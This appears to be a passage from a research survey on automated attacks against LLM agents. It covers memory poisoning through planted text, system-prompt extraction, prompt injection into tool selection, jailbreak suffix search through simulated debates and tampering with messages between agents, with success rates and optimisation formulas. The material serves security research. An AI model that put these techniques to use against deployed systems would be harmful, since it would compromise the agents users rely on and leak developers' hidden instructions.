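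*Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (Nair, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SWORD, which splits the overall feedback by agent. When the optimiser revises an agent, SWORD also gives it the outputs of the agents upstream. If the spokesperson said "Venus" because that answer was in the checker's notes, the optimiser can trace the answer to those notes before it changes the spokesperson's prompt. The main comparisons test SWORD's joint search over prompts and connections against simpler searches, so they do not show how much the upstream outputs help.

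Blaming a single agent for a failure may be unwise. In *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the feedback on a piece of software, along with all the agents' messages, and name the agents that had performed badly. Rewriting the prompts of all the named agents worked more consistently than rewriting the prompt of one of them, chosen at random, in each round. Several agents may well contribute to a mistake in a long software project, and if only one is fixed, the others could repeat it.

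### What an outside attacker lacks

All four of these methods for developers need records from inside the system. An attacker with black-box access sees only the final output, and one who has planted a web page may not even see that.

| Method | Information it uses | Available with black-box access? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentGrad | Each agent's prompt and output, and reruns from any point | No |
| ADOPT | Workflow code, prompts and full records of runs | No |
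| SWORD | Outputs of every agent | No |
| Shen and colleagues' method | All messages between agents | No |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | Messages sent to one agent | No, it needs an interception point |
| Liang and colleagues' attack | Final answers to the attacker's questions | Yes |

Better information would solve only part of the attacker's problem. A developer who finds that the checker is at fault can edit the checker's prompt and leave the other agents' prompts alone. An attacker can usually edit only one piece of text, which every agent handles in turn, so a change that gets it past the checker may make the researcher agent drop it.

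### Rehearsing on a local copy

An attacker can obtain internal records by building a surrogate of the whole system. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, do this in an attack called PIPEPOISON. The attacker plants text in outside material and wants it to influence an agent in a later session. To succeed, a false claim has to pass three stages:

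1. **Writing:** the agent stores the claim in its long-term memory, usually after summarising or rewriting it.
2. **Retrieval:** a later question brings up the stored entry.
3. **Use:** the entry changes the agent's answer or action.

PIPEPOISON attacks successive stages of one agent's memory, not separate agents exchanging messages. The credit assignment problem is similar, because each stage works on what the previous one produced. PIPEPOISON runs every candidate through local copies of a memory system and measures the result of each stage, without receiving feedback from the victim.

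The stages can interfere with each other. Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems. After changes meant to make the planted text easier to retrieve, the false claim survived the writing stage in 47.3% of cases, down from 59.4%. The memory system's rewriting reduced the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

The next table compares PIPEPOISON with MINJA, an earlier attack, and MemMorph, the most successful of the six rivals tested. The figures are averages over 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. In these tests the local copy had the same components as the victim.

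| Attack | Claim written | Entry retrieved | Claim used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| PIPEPOISON | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |

MINJA normally works by talking to the agent, but Zang and colleagues adapted it to planted text, so its figures may not reflect the original attack. The false claim survived writing in only 58.3% of cases. MINJA's entries were retrieved 87.6% of the time but used only 48.2% of the time, and an entry counts as retrieved even if it lost the false claim during writing. Most of the failures therefore began at the writing stage. An attacker who looked only at retrieval and use would probably think that the agent often read the false claim and ignored it, and so try to fix the wrong stage.

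PIPEPOISON chooses which stage to work on by calculating how much each one loses. If w, r and u are the scores for writing, retrieval and use, each between 0 and 1, the losses are

writing: 1 − w

retrieval: w(1 − r)

use: wr(1 − u)

The quiz panel's probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 give losses of 0.10, 0.27 and 0.13, the same as the shares of claims the three agents dropped. The stage with the lowest score does not always have the largest loss. If the scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the use stage has the lowest score, but the losses are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.36, so PIPEPOISON works on the writing stage first.

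Zang and colleagues measured how much this helps on one matched pair of copy and victim. When the search used only the success or failure of each rehearsal, its attacks worked 43% of the time. Separate scores for the stages raised this to 52%, and the loss rule raised it to 73%. The first gain may come partly from replacing pass or fail with graded scores. The second is better evidence that credit assignment helps, because both searches used the same stage scores and differed in how they chose what to revise.

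An attacker may not know which components the victim uses. PIPEPOISON can therefore test its attack on several different copies at once, giving more weight to the copies and stages that cause the most difficulty. In one test, it used three copies and then attacked victims whose framework, memory system, language model and search model all differed from those in the copies. It succeeded 58% to 64% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% on victims that matched one of the copies.

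Too much rehearsal overfits an attack to the copies. When Zang and colleagues required the search to reach a higher score before stopping, the attack's success rate rose from 73% to 91% on a victim that matched the copies, but fell from 67–69% to 46–58% on three victims that differed from them. All the copies and victims came from the same pool of three open-source agent frameworks and four open-source memory systems, so a privately built system could differ more from an attacker's copies than any victim in these tests did.

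## Fitting the optimiser's instructions to the domain

An optimiser prompt, like PIPEPOISON's over-rehearsed attacks, can suit one target and not another. The prompt gives the LLM optimiser its goal, a description of the target and instructions for interpreting results, and its writer usually has a particular kind of task in mind. Fitting the prompt to its domain, or domain calibration, matters to testers because a search with badly fitted instructions may fail even when the target is easy to attack.

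### The parts of an optimiser prompt

The table divides an optimiser prompt into six parts and compares the quiz panel with two other targets. One is a coding team whose agents write, test and review a program. The attacker wants the program to include an unneeded function that prints a greeting. The other is a single agent with long-term memory. The attacker wants it to answer "Venus" in a later session.

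| Part | Quiz panel | Coding team | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The answer is "Venus" | The program has the extra function | A later answer is "Venus" |
| Description of the target | Who speaks to whom, and who speaks last | Who writes, tests and reviews | What the memory stores, rewrites and retrieves |
| Domain knowledge | Facts about planets | The programming language and its conventions | The requests this user tends to make |
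| Permitted edits | Extra text, same question | Extra text, same specification | One planted note |
| Form of the feedback | The panel's reply | Test results and error messages | The stage at which the claim disappeared |
| Success criterion | The letter of the answer | The function is there and the tests pass | The share of later sessions with the wrong answer |

If the goal or the success criterion doesn't match the target, the search finds the wrong candidates. A criterion that tests only for the greeting function will accept candidates that break the rest of the program, even though the team's tester would reject such a program. For the memory agent, a criterion that covers only the current session will favour text that works immediately but is gone by the next day.

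A wrong description of the target wastes queries, and the mistake is harder to notice because the panel's replies may never reveal it. If the prompt wrongly names the checker as the last speaker, the optimiser will write for the checker while the spokesperson keeps rejecting the claim.

Domain knowledge affects how plausible the candidates are. A quiz panel might confuse Venus, the hottest planet, with the planet closest to the Sun. An optimiser with instructions about function names and unit tests is less likely to suggest Venus.

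The rules on permitted edits can be too loose or too strict. Without a rule that protects the question, the optimiser can replace it with an easier one, as in candidate C in the earlier example. A limit of one short sentence might suit the quiz panel but, for a memory system, exclude every note that would remain after the system summarises its contents.

The form of the feedback determines what the optimiser tries to fix. An instruction to study error messages is useless when the target replies in ordinary sentences. If the only feedback on the memory agent is "failed", the optimiser may work on the wrong stage. PIPEPOISON's separate scores address this problem.

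### What MemoryDojo gives its optimiser

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how a single planted text affects an agent's later sessions. The agents did office work, travel planning, banking and team messaging, and each used one of five memory systems. The text appeared once, in a tool's output during the first session, and after that could influence the agent only through memory.

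The LLM optimiser received three kinds of information before the search:

- the objective, such as getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel
- a description of the memory system, covering what it takes in, how it changes and stores it, how it retrieves it and how the agent sees the result
- a general description of the domain, covering what the application can do and what kinds of task and tool output occur in it

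After each trial, the optimiser was given the number of later sessions that met the objective and the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. It also got rough evidence of where the text had been lost, with a few failed sessions as examples. A candidate could be chosen at the end only if the agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks with it as with a reference text.

The next table shows results when all tasks came from one domain. It gives the shares of later tasks and of first sessions in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

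| Memory system | Later tasks, before search | Later tasks, after search | First session, before search | First session, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 25.3% | 19.4% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 23.1% | 4.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 9.7% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 23.1% | 24.7% |

On A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, the optimised texts did better in later sessions and worse in the first. A search that used the success criterion from single-session attacks would have scored this as a decline. This is good, if unsurprising, evidence that the success criterion has to fit the goal.

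The search also improved different stages in different systems. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and after the search, some trace of the text got into its memory in 77.4% of runs, up from 60.8%. In Letta, the main change came at a later stage. When the memory returned the text, the agent acted on it in 64.1% of tasks, up from 23.6%.

The optimiser made little progress against Graphiti, even with a description of the memory system. In one run from before the search, which Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its retrieval returned only short facts about how things were related, and these left the text out.

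None of this shows how much the descriptions contributed. Yang and colleagues compared unoptimised texts with the whole procedure, which also included repeated trials, feedback and selection. They did not run the search without the memory description, without the domain description, or with a description of the wrong system. The optimiser wrote one of the starting candidates from the objective and the descriptions before it had any feedback. A separate score for that candidate could have helped to show their effect, but the results do not include one.

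### A template for hidden instructions

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents EXTRAHERO, an attack that tries to reconstruct a system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to a model. It starts from a template of the parts that such instructions usually contain and works through them in stages. Before each stage, it prepares three components to match the target's domain: one that writes questions, one that analyses the replies and one that monitors progress.

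Li and colleagues scored their attack partly by the share of the original's structural keywords that it recovered. This share ranged from 4.0% to 76.9% across six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers. They attribute the lowest score to that agent's tool descriptions, which were far longer than the compact version the attack produced. The same method can therefore work much better on one agent than on another of the same general type, although some of the spread may come from how the score is calculated.

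The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, covers three modules. On chatbots, revision with written feedback recovered 17.1% of the keywords. Adding only the division into stages lowered this to 13.6%, and adding only the progress monitor lowered it to 14.3%, but all three together recovered 21.5%. The template-based stages seem to help only when something stops the search from getting stuck in them. No version leaves out only the domain alignment, so its effect is unknown.

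Li and colleagues also suggest why two earlier extraction methods did poorly on these targets. The methods' objectives may have been tuned for short user prompts, while modern system prompts are long and structured. Li and colleagues did not retune the older methods to test this explanation.

### Separate instructions for maths, reasoning and code

Work on ordinary prompt improvement comes closer to a controlled test. *MASPO* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) improved the prompts of a chain of four agents, two that proposed solutions and two that criticised them. It used separate optimiser prompts for mathematics, scientific reasoning and code. The code prompt directs the optimiser to specific bugs and format errors, while the reasoning prompt directs it to give short, general guidance and avoid long templates.

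The judges' instructions also differed. In mathematics, the judge of intermediate work was told to prefer accurate reasoning with clearly stated results. In code, it was told to choose the draft that would give the next agent the best starting point for repairs.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points on three maths benchmarks, 6.4 points on two coding benchmarks and about 10 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. But each domain had its own optimiser prompt, and no experiment tested the maths prompt on coding tasks or the coding prompt on maths tasks. The gains therefore show that the method works with instructions tailored to the domain, but not what would happen with the wrong instructions.

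Wang and colleagues did try something similar with the agents' starting prompts. In one test they began the search with prompts from the wrong domain, such as maths prompts for coding tasks, and in another with a bare instruction to answer the question.

| Version | Average accuracy over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 65.31% |
| Normal starting prompts | 70.39% |
| Bare starting prompts | 69.95% |
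| Wrong-domain starting prompts | 69.72% |
| Normal starting prompts, weaker optimiser and judge | 67.70% |

The wrong-domain start lowered accuracy by only 0.67 points. Most of that came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy fell from 58.08% to 55.56%, a difference of five questions out of 198. The search evidently recovered from a bad starting point, but the optimiser prompt and judge still fitted the domain and may be what corrected the agents' prompts.

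### Adding an expert's knowledge

The knowledge can also come from an expert, as in EGO-Prompt, a method Zhao and colleagues built to predict hospital admissions in a pandemic, the severity of road crashes, and people's choice of transport. An expert first writes a set of causal statements, for example that a driver's blood alcohol level makes a fatal crash more likely. For each case, one model picks out what is relevant and another uses it to make the prediction. The method then uses written feedback to revise the prompts and the expert's statements, and it can add, delete or edit statements.

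EGO-Prompt's average F1 score was higher than the best rival method's by a relative 7.3% with GPT-4o mini (0.410 compared with 0.382), 12.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.1% with GPT-5-mini.

An ablation with GPT-4o mini separates the expert's knowledge from its revision. The figures are F1 scores.

| Version | Hospital admissions | Crash severity | Transport choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
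| No expert statements | 0.359 | 0.243 | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Expert statements fixed, prediction prompt revised | 0.337 | 0.246 | 0.418 | 0.334 |
| Expert statements revised, prediction prompt fixed | 0.354 | 0.257 | 0.418 | 0.343 |
| Both revised | 0.399 | 0.333 | 0.498 | 0.410 |

The expert's statements helped only when the search could correct them and adjust the prediction prompt at the same time. If this holds for attacks, a fixed paragraph of domain knowledge in an optimiser prompt may help less than its author expects.

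There are two reasons for caution. First, Zhao and colleagues report the best of three runs on test sets of about 100 cases. At that size, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the first three rows are effectively tied. Second, they put the knowledge in the text that the search was revising rather than in standing instructions for the optimiser.

Different tasks seem to need different prompt edits. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined about 20,000 combinations of prompt, question and result from several prompt optimisers, and found that the link between a type of edit and correct answers varied between groups of tasks. The study is observational, so it can't establish that the edits caused the differences, but it gives some reason to doubt that one list of recommended edits would suit every domain.

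### An experiment that could settle it

Attacks often succeed at very different rates in different domains. Agent-in-the-Middle, for instance, added a function to code much more reliably than it shifted quiz answers in a tree of agents. The task, the goal and the test for success all differed between these two cases, and any of them could explain the gap, so it doesn't establish that the optimiser prompt suited code better. The same caution applies to the differences between MASPO's gains.

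A better test would try every optimiser prompt in every domain. Within each domain, the target, optimiser model, judge and query budget would stay the same, and held-out cases would provide the final score. The goal and success criterion would also stay fixed, because a search that tries to add a greeting function to a quiz answer fails by definition. The experiment would swap the other four parts of the prompt: the description of the target, the domain knowledge, the permitted edits and the form of the feedback.

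The table gives invented success rates for such an experiment. The last row is for a general prompt of similar length with no domain information.

| Optimiser prompt written for | Tested on quiz panel | Tested on coding team | Tested on memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz panel | 44% | 70% | 18% |
| Coding team | 38% | 76% | 20% |
| Memory agent | 39% | 73% | 27% |
| No particular domain | 43% | 74% | 24% |

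Write s(i, j) for the success rate when the search uses the prompt for domain i on domain j. The effect of matching is

[s(1,1) + s(2,2) + s(3,3)] / 3 − (sum of the six mismatched rates) / 6

which here is 49% − 43%, or 6 points. Each domain counts equally in both averages, so it makes no difference that the coding team is easier to attack. Each prompt also counts equally in both, so a prompt that is simply better written gets no unfair credit. Someone who ran only the three matched searches would see rates of 44%, 76% and 27%, and could not tell from them whether matching had any effect.

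In this example, the general prompt averages 47%. The right domain information raises that by only 2 points, while the wrong information lowers it by 4 points. Calibration would then be useful but not necessary, and the main lesson would be to avoid instructions written for a different domain. The case for calibration being necessary would be much stronger if the general prompt had scored close to zero.

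With these rates, the 6-point effect would reach two standard errors with about 115 held-out cases for each combination of prompt and domain, or a little over 1,000 test runs for the nine combinations in the formula. Two searches with the same prompt can also produce very different candidates, so each combination would need several separate searches. The number of searches and test runs required may be one reason nobody appears to have published such a study, for attacks or for ordinary prompt improvement.

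No attack paper seems to state the need for domain calibration as a limitation of its method. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, comes closest. It notes that existing attacks are of limited use on other multi-agent systems because they rely on particular features of the target, such as memory retrieval, repeated debate or tools that the agent can run. An attack that needs a debate will fail where there is none, however well written the optimiser prompt is. The need for calibration is therefore an inference from how researchers build these systems, and they have not measured it.

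### Whether the optimiser can manage without

A capable optimiser might not need instructions that describe the domain. It can infer from one reply by the quiz panel that the target answers questions about planets. Hofer and colleagues gave their attacker model one general catalogue of strategies for all four domains, and showed it the agent's replies and tool calls after each attempt. The texts they optimised over many tasks did at least as well as those for a single task, and also worked in domains not used in the search.

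They suggest that this is partly because the agent's own input already contains much of the domain knowledge that an optimiser prompt could supply. The input includes the names of the tools, the format for calling them and the details of the user's situation, so the planted text only has to steer the agent towards using them.

This is the best evidence that calibration is not strictly necessary, but it concerns finished texts, not the instructions that produced them, and a calibrated prompt might have done better still. Hofer and colleagues also found that texts optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so knowing which model is under attack may matter more than knowing what it is used for. In MASPO, by contrast, prompts optimised on the small Qwen3-8B raised the average accuracy of four larger models by 2 to 4 points. The difference is probably that MASPO's instructions were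 helpful, so the larger models did not resist them.

Other systems let a model write the strategy. *AgenticRed* (2026) notes that most automated attack methods depend on carefully written instructions and hand-designed workflows, and it searches for better designs automatically. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) have a coding agent rewrite the whole attack program after each round of scores. On models kept out of the search, its average success rate was 17.0 points higher than that of the strongest rival method. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) builds a library of strategies from its own attempts on different tasks and target models. Freenor and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale, with an optimiser that wrote additions to the attack-writing model's instructions.

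These systems fit the optimiser's instructions to the target by trial rather than by hand, which uses up queries. A trial against the panel takes only one question, but a trial against an agent with memory can take ten or more sessions, so a good description of the target at the start could save a large part of the query budget there.

How well this works should also depend on the optimiser. When Wang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-8B as both optimiser and judge, average accuracy fell by 2.69 points, about four times the drop from wrong-domain starting prompts. Chu and colleagues warn that AgentGrad may be less stable with a weak optimiser, which has to interpret the failures and rewrite the prompts. A weak optimiser might therefore gain more from detailed domain instructions than a strong one, but this is also untested.

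### Fitting one test too well

Calibration can also fit prompts too closely to a benchmark. Some of the prompts that MASPO produced for its coding benchmark forbid comments, type hints, error handling and helper functions. Another tells the agent to follow the worked examples when they contradict the problem description. These rules may raise the score on short, automatically marked exercises, but few programmers would want them on a real project.

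Attack searches can overfit in the same way. An optimiser that always sees the same ten quiz questions may write text that depends on their wording. Zhao and colleagues say that TextGrad's prompts similarly drift towards the details of individual cases. Melcer and colleagues saw no such overfitting in 100 revisions, so it probably depends on the task and the model.

*MemoryDojo* takes several precautions against this. The search runs in a practice environment whose tasks, data and tool names differ from those in the final test. The tool names also change from one run to the next. A filter looks for candidates that mention a practice tool or repeat the wording of a practice task. The domain description comes from the practice environment too, so the optimiser is never given the test tasks.

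Even so, the practice runs always began with an empty memory, unlike some of the tests. Yang and colleagues later filled the agents' memories with about 48 ordinary conversations before planting the text. The Letta agent then acted on the text in none of the later tasks, compared with about 15% without the earlier conversations. The attack also weakened on the other four systems, so a crowded memory probably makes any planted text harder to retrieve. But if the practice runs had used full memories, the search might have found a text that worked better in them.

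## Results compared with gradients, reinforcement learning and people

A well-fitted optimiser prompt is worth writing only if the resulting search does as well as the alternatives. Gradient methods require access to the model's weights, and reinforcement learning requires computing time to train an attacker, but anyone can write attacks by hand. Few studies have compared an LLM optimiser with any of these alternatives on the same task.

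### One task, with and without gradients

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison. It attacks a single agent that picks a tool from a library. A search model called the retriever finds the five tool descriptions that best match the user's request, and a language model picks one of the five. The attacker publishes one extra tool and wants the agent to pick it for a certain kind of task. The attacker can't query the agent or see its library, so they develop the tool's description on a surrogate with its own retriever, language model and small set of tools.

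The description has one part that gets the tool into the top five and another that gets the model to pick it. Shi and colleagues produced both parts in two ways:

- **LLM search:** A language model writes the retrieval part by summarising what the sample requests have in common. For the selection part, it runs a tree search modelled on TAP. In each round it writes two variants of every surviving text, and the surrogate tries each variant on five sample requests. The number of times the surrogate picks the attacker's tool decides which variants survive, and the results go into the feedback for the next round.
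- **Gradient search:** The program changes individual tokens, using gradients from the surrogate's retriever for the retrieval part and from its language model for the selection part. The selection part takes 400 iterations.

They tested the attacks on two collections of tools, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (9,650 tools), with 700 user requests for each. The table shows how often the agent picked the attacker's tool.

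| Model choosing the tool | MetaTool, LLM search | MetaTool, gradient | ToolBench, LLM search | ToolBench, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.0% | 99.7% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.1% | 100% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.1% | 96.1% | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
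| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 91.6% | 78.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 91.9% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 94.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 88.8% |

The gradient search and the LLM search are close on MetaTool, but the gradient search is ahead on ToolBench. All of that lead comes from the open models, where the gradient search averaged 94.6% and the LLM search 84.4%. On the four closed models, the LLM search was slightly ahead, with 83.8% against 83.1% on ToolBench and 91.1% against 88.8% on MetaTool. These small gaps mean little, because the 700 requests in each collection cover only seven tasks, and each method wrote one description per task.

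The comparison is also uneven because the LLM search used Llama-3.3-70B both as the optimiser and in the surrogate, while the gradient search used the much smaller Llama-3-8B. On one MetaTool task, Shi and colleagues gave both methods the same surrogate model. With Llama-3-8B, the LLM search averaged 95.3% over the eight targets and the gradient search 96.5%. With the older Llama-2-7B, the LLM search still averaged 95.1%, but the gradient search fell to 81.4%.

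The LLM search still used a 70-billion-parameter model to write its variants in those tests. The search's average fell to 69.0% when Llama-2-7B wrote them and rose to 99.0% when GPT-4o did. So the LLM search seems to depend mainly on the model that writes the variants, and the gradient search on the model that supplies the gradients.

The LLM search also needed fewer examples. With one sample request instead of five, the gradient search succeeded 32% of the time against GPT-4o, while the LLM search never fell below 92%. This is probably because a language model asked to describe a tool writes a general description anyway, whereas a token-by-token search fits the wording of the requests it has seen.

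Shi and colleagues count the LLM search's model calls on that task as

(B + B × m) × rounds

where B is the number of variants per round and m is the number of sample requests. With B = 2 and m = 5, one round takes 12 calls. Their reported total for that setting is also 12, so the search finished in a single round. It did the same with three, four and five variants. Only the search with one variant per round had to continue, for five rounds and 30 calls.

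The gradient search ran 400 iterations, each with at least one forward and backward pass through its model. Thirty calls to a 70-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as 260 calls of the same length to an 8-billion-parameter one, so the LLM search probably used less compute, though the difference was smaller than 12 to 400.

### Fourteen optimisers with equal computing

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 methods that search for a short string of tokens, limiting each run to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about as many as one original GCG run. The task was the one GCG was built for, making a model begin its reply with chosen words. Each method had 45 runs against each of four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods in every run by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks.

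PAL came first with a mean rank of about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5. Both are variants of GCG, which averaged about 4.5. PAL samples candidates slightly differently, and MAC adds momentum. Of the two, only PAL beat GCG by the 1.48 ranks needed for significance. The ranking by loss agreed closely with a ranking by jailbreak success (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order).

RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, ranked about fifth, level with GCG. This fits the earlier finding by Hofer and colleagues that GCG did about as well with random replacement tokens. PAL ranked about two places above RAL, so the gradient may have helped, but PAL also tested 128 candidates per step, while RAL tested only 32.

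RAL uses the target's output probabilities to compute the loss, so an attacker who sees only text could not run it, even though it needs no gradient.

None of the 14 methods was an LLM optimiser. The closest were BEAST and AdvDecoding, in which a language model suggests likely next tokens and the program keeps those that lower the loss. The model does not read failed attempts or give advice. Both methods ranked low, but they are designed to stop after using less than a tenth of the computing allowance. They ranked higher with smaller allowances, though still below PAL, RAL and MAC.

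Ben-Tov and Sharif left LLM optimisers out of the benchmark. They describe these optimisers as usually built for one task and limited to text that the proposing model would write anyway. That limit could be an advantage against a target that rejects odd strings of tokens, so the ranking doesn't show where an LLM optimiser would have placed. A fair test would have to count the optimiser's own compute. TROPT did this for AdvDecoding's helper model, and the same method would work for any optimiser with open weights, but not for a closed model of unknown size.

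### Gradients through a simulated debate

Both of these comparisons concern single models or agents. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, adapted gradient search to groups. Their attacker has the weights of one agent and knows nothing about the others. A suffix that fools the known agent may fail as soon as another agent objects, so their method, M-Spoiler, simulates such objections while searching for a suffix.

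If the attacker has the weights of the quiz panel's researcher, M-Spoiler can simulate a debate between the researcher and a stubborn copy of it. The copy insists on "Mercury" when the researcher answers "Venus" and agrees when it answers "Mercury". A third copy picks the most stubborn of several replies. M-Spoiler computes a separate gradient at each turn, through the researcher only, so it never has to pass one through the messages between agents. It then tests candidate suffixes in the same debate.

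With two turns, the score to be lowered is

(L₁ + 0.6 × L₂) / 1.6

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses for the wrong answer before and after the objection. Suppose one suffix gives "Venus" a probability of 61% in the first turn but only 5% in the second. Its losses are 0.5 and 3, and its score is 1.44. Another suffix gives 45% and 37%, for losses of 0.8 and 1 and a score of 0.88. GCG, which sees only the first turn, would prefer the first suffix, while M-Spoiler prefers the second.

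The main experiments optimised suffixes on the small open model Qwen2-7B. Two agents, one of them Qwen2, then discussed whether a prompt was harmful, and the attack succeeded if both agreed on the wrong answer.

| Qwen2's partner | GCG | M-Spoiler, two turns | M-Spoiler, three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 57.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% | 7.6% | 17.7% |
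| Qwen2 | 95.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.1% | 47.9% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 15.3% | 9.7% |
| Average | 37.2% | 49.3% | 55.8% |

Rehearsing the debate clearly helps, but M-Spoiler also used more computing. Both methods had up to 500 iterations, but each M-Spoiler iteration included a debate for every candidate.

The result was similar on multiple-choice algebra questions, a task closer to the quiz panel's. Averaged over the same six partners, the agents settled on the attacker's option 68.5% of the time with GCG and 77.4% with M-Spoiler. Without an attack, they chose that option 11.8% of the time. This rate was much higher on some other tasks. When the agents judged whether one sentence followed from another, they gave the attacker's answer in up to 76% of cases even without an attack, so the raw success rates there are a poor measure of the attacks' effect.

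Liu and colleagues also replaced GCG with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that needs the model's loss but no gradients. AutoDAN alone averaged 46.0% over the six pairs, compared with 37.2% for GCG. With the simulated debate added, AutoDAN reached 49.1% and GCG 49.3%, so the simulated debate appears to matter more than the gradient, at least on this task.

Knowing one agent was nearly as useful to the attacker as knowing both. For Qwen2 and Llama 2, the success rate was 57.6% when the attacker knew only Qwen2 and 62.2% when the attacker knew both models. When the attacker knew neither agent, suffixes made on Qwen2 worked on 4.2% of the 48 prompts (two) for Llama 3 with Vicuna and 6.3% (three) for Llama 3 with Guanaco. But Vicuna and Guanaco were hard to manipulate even when the attacker knew their partner, so not knowing either agent explains only part of the drop.

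Both attacks succeeded less often when more copies of Llama 3 took part in the discussion. M-Spoiler's success rate fell from 96.5% with two agents to 35.4% with six and 9.4% with 101, while GCG's fell from 72.9% to 30.6% and 6.2%. Part of the drop may come from a change in the decision rule, since groups of three or more decided by majority vote.

### Training an attacker in advance

An attacker can also train a model beforehand, so that the model needs no search on a new task. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with MAST in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*. MAST alters messages between agents over several rounds. In each round, an attack model selects which agent's incoming message to change and how, or leaves the messages alone. The altered message must stay close in meaning to the original.

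The training data come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of moves against a simulated multi-agent system. The search chooses which branch to extend by the highest value of

average value + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is 0.6. Suppose N is 20. A branch with an average value of 0.5 after 10 visits scores 0.83, and one with an average of 0.4 after two visits scores 1.13. The search therefore extends the less explored branch, even though its average is lower.

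MAST tries each new move once in the simulated system, and GPT-4o estimates how far the move has pushed the system off course. When two moves from the same position differ enough in value, they form a training pair. The attack model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better move relative to the worse one. For each pair, the quantity to be increased is

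Δ = log(p₁ / r₁) − log(p₂ / r₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's current probabilities for the better and worse moves, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities before training. If training doubles the first and halves the second, Δ rises from 0 to 1.39. There is no numerical gradient through the target system here. The gradients go through the attack model, which the attacker owns.

Yan and colleagues compared MAST, a trained attacker, with Agent-in-the-Middle, whose external model revises its instructions as it reads intercepted messages. This is the closest to a direct comparison between a trained attacker and an LLM optimiser on multi-agent systems. Over six tasks and three arrangements of agents, MAST averaged 82.9%, compared with 67.2% for the version of Agent-in-the-Middle that aims for a particular wrong result. The gap was smallest in chains (83.0% against 74.5%) and largest in trees (85.3%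 against 60.5%).

The test favours MAST in two ways. First, MAST chooses its own goal for each task, and an attack counts as successful if that goal appears in the final output, so it can avoid goals that are hard to reach. Yan and colleagues credit this freedom for MAST's results on complex tasks. Second, they averaged Agent-in-the-Middle's results over its three levels of persuasiveness, although He and colleagues had found the strongest level far more effective than the weakest.

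Comparing attack models within MAST is more informative, because all of them could choose their own goals. MultiAgentBench has team coding and research tasks, HumanEval has programming problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions.

| Attack model | MultiAgentBench | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained | 63.7% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not trained | 56.4% | 54.8% | 57.5% |
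| Qwen3-8B, not trained | 34.2% | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84.5% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not trained | 31.9% | 34.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.2% | 74.6% | 80.7% |

Training more than doubled the small models' success rates, raising them well above those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training tasks came from the same three benchmarks, so the small models, unlike the large ones, had trained on similar problems. GPT-4o and Gemini also planned each attack as it unfolded and did not revise failed attacks. The table therefore shows that training beats prompting, but not whether it beats a search that learns from failures.

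Most of these attacks targeted agents running Llama-3.1-70B. When the agents ran GPT-4o instead, MAST's average fell from 81.8% to 71.5%. That drop of about ten points is two-thirds of MAST's lead over Agent-in-the-Middle, though Yan and colleagues call such drops marginal.

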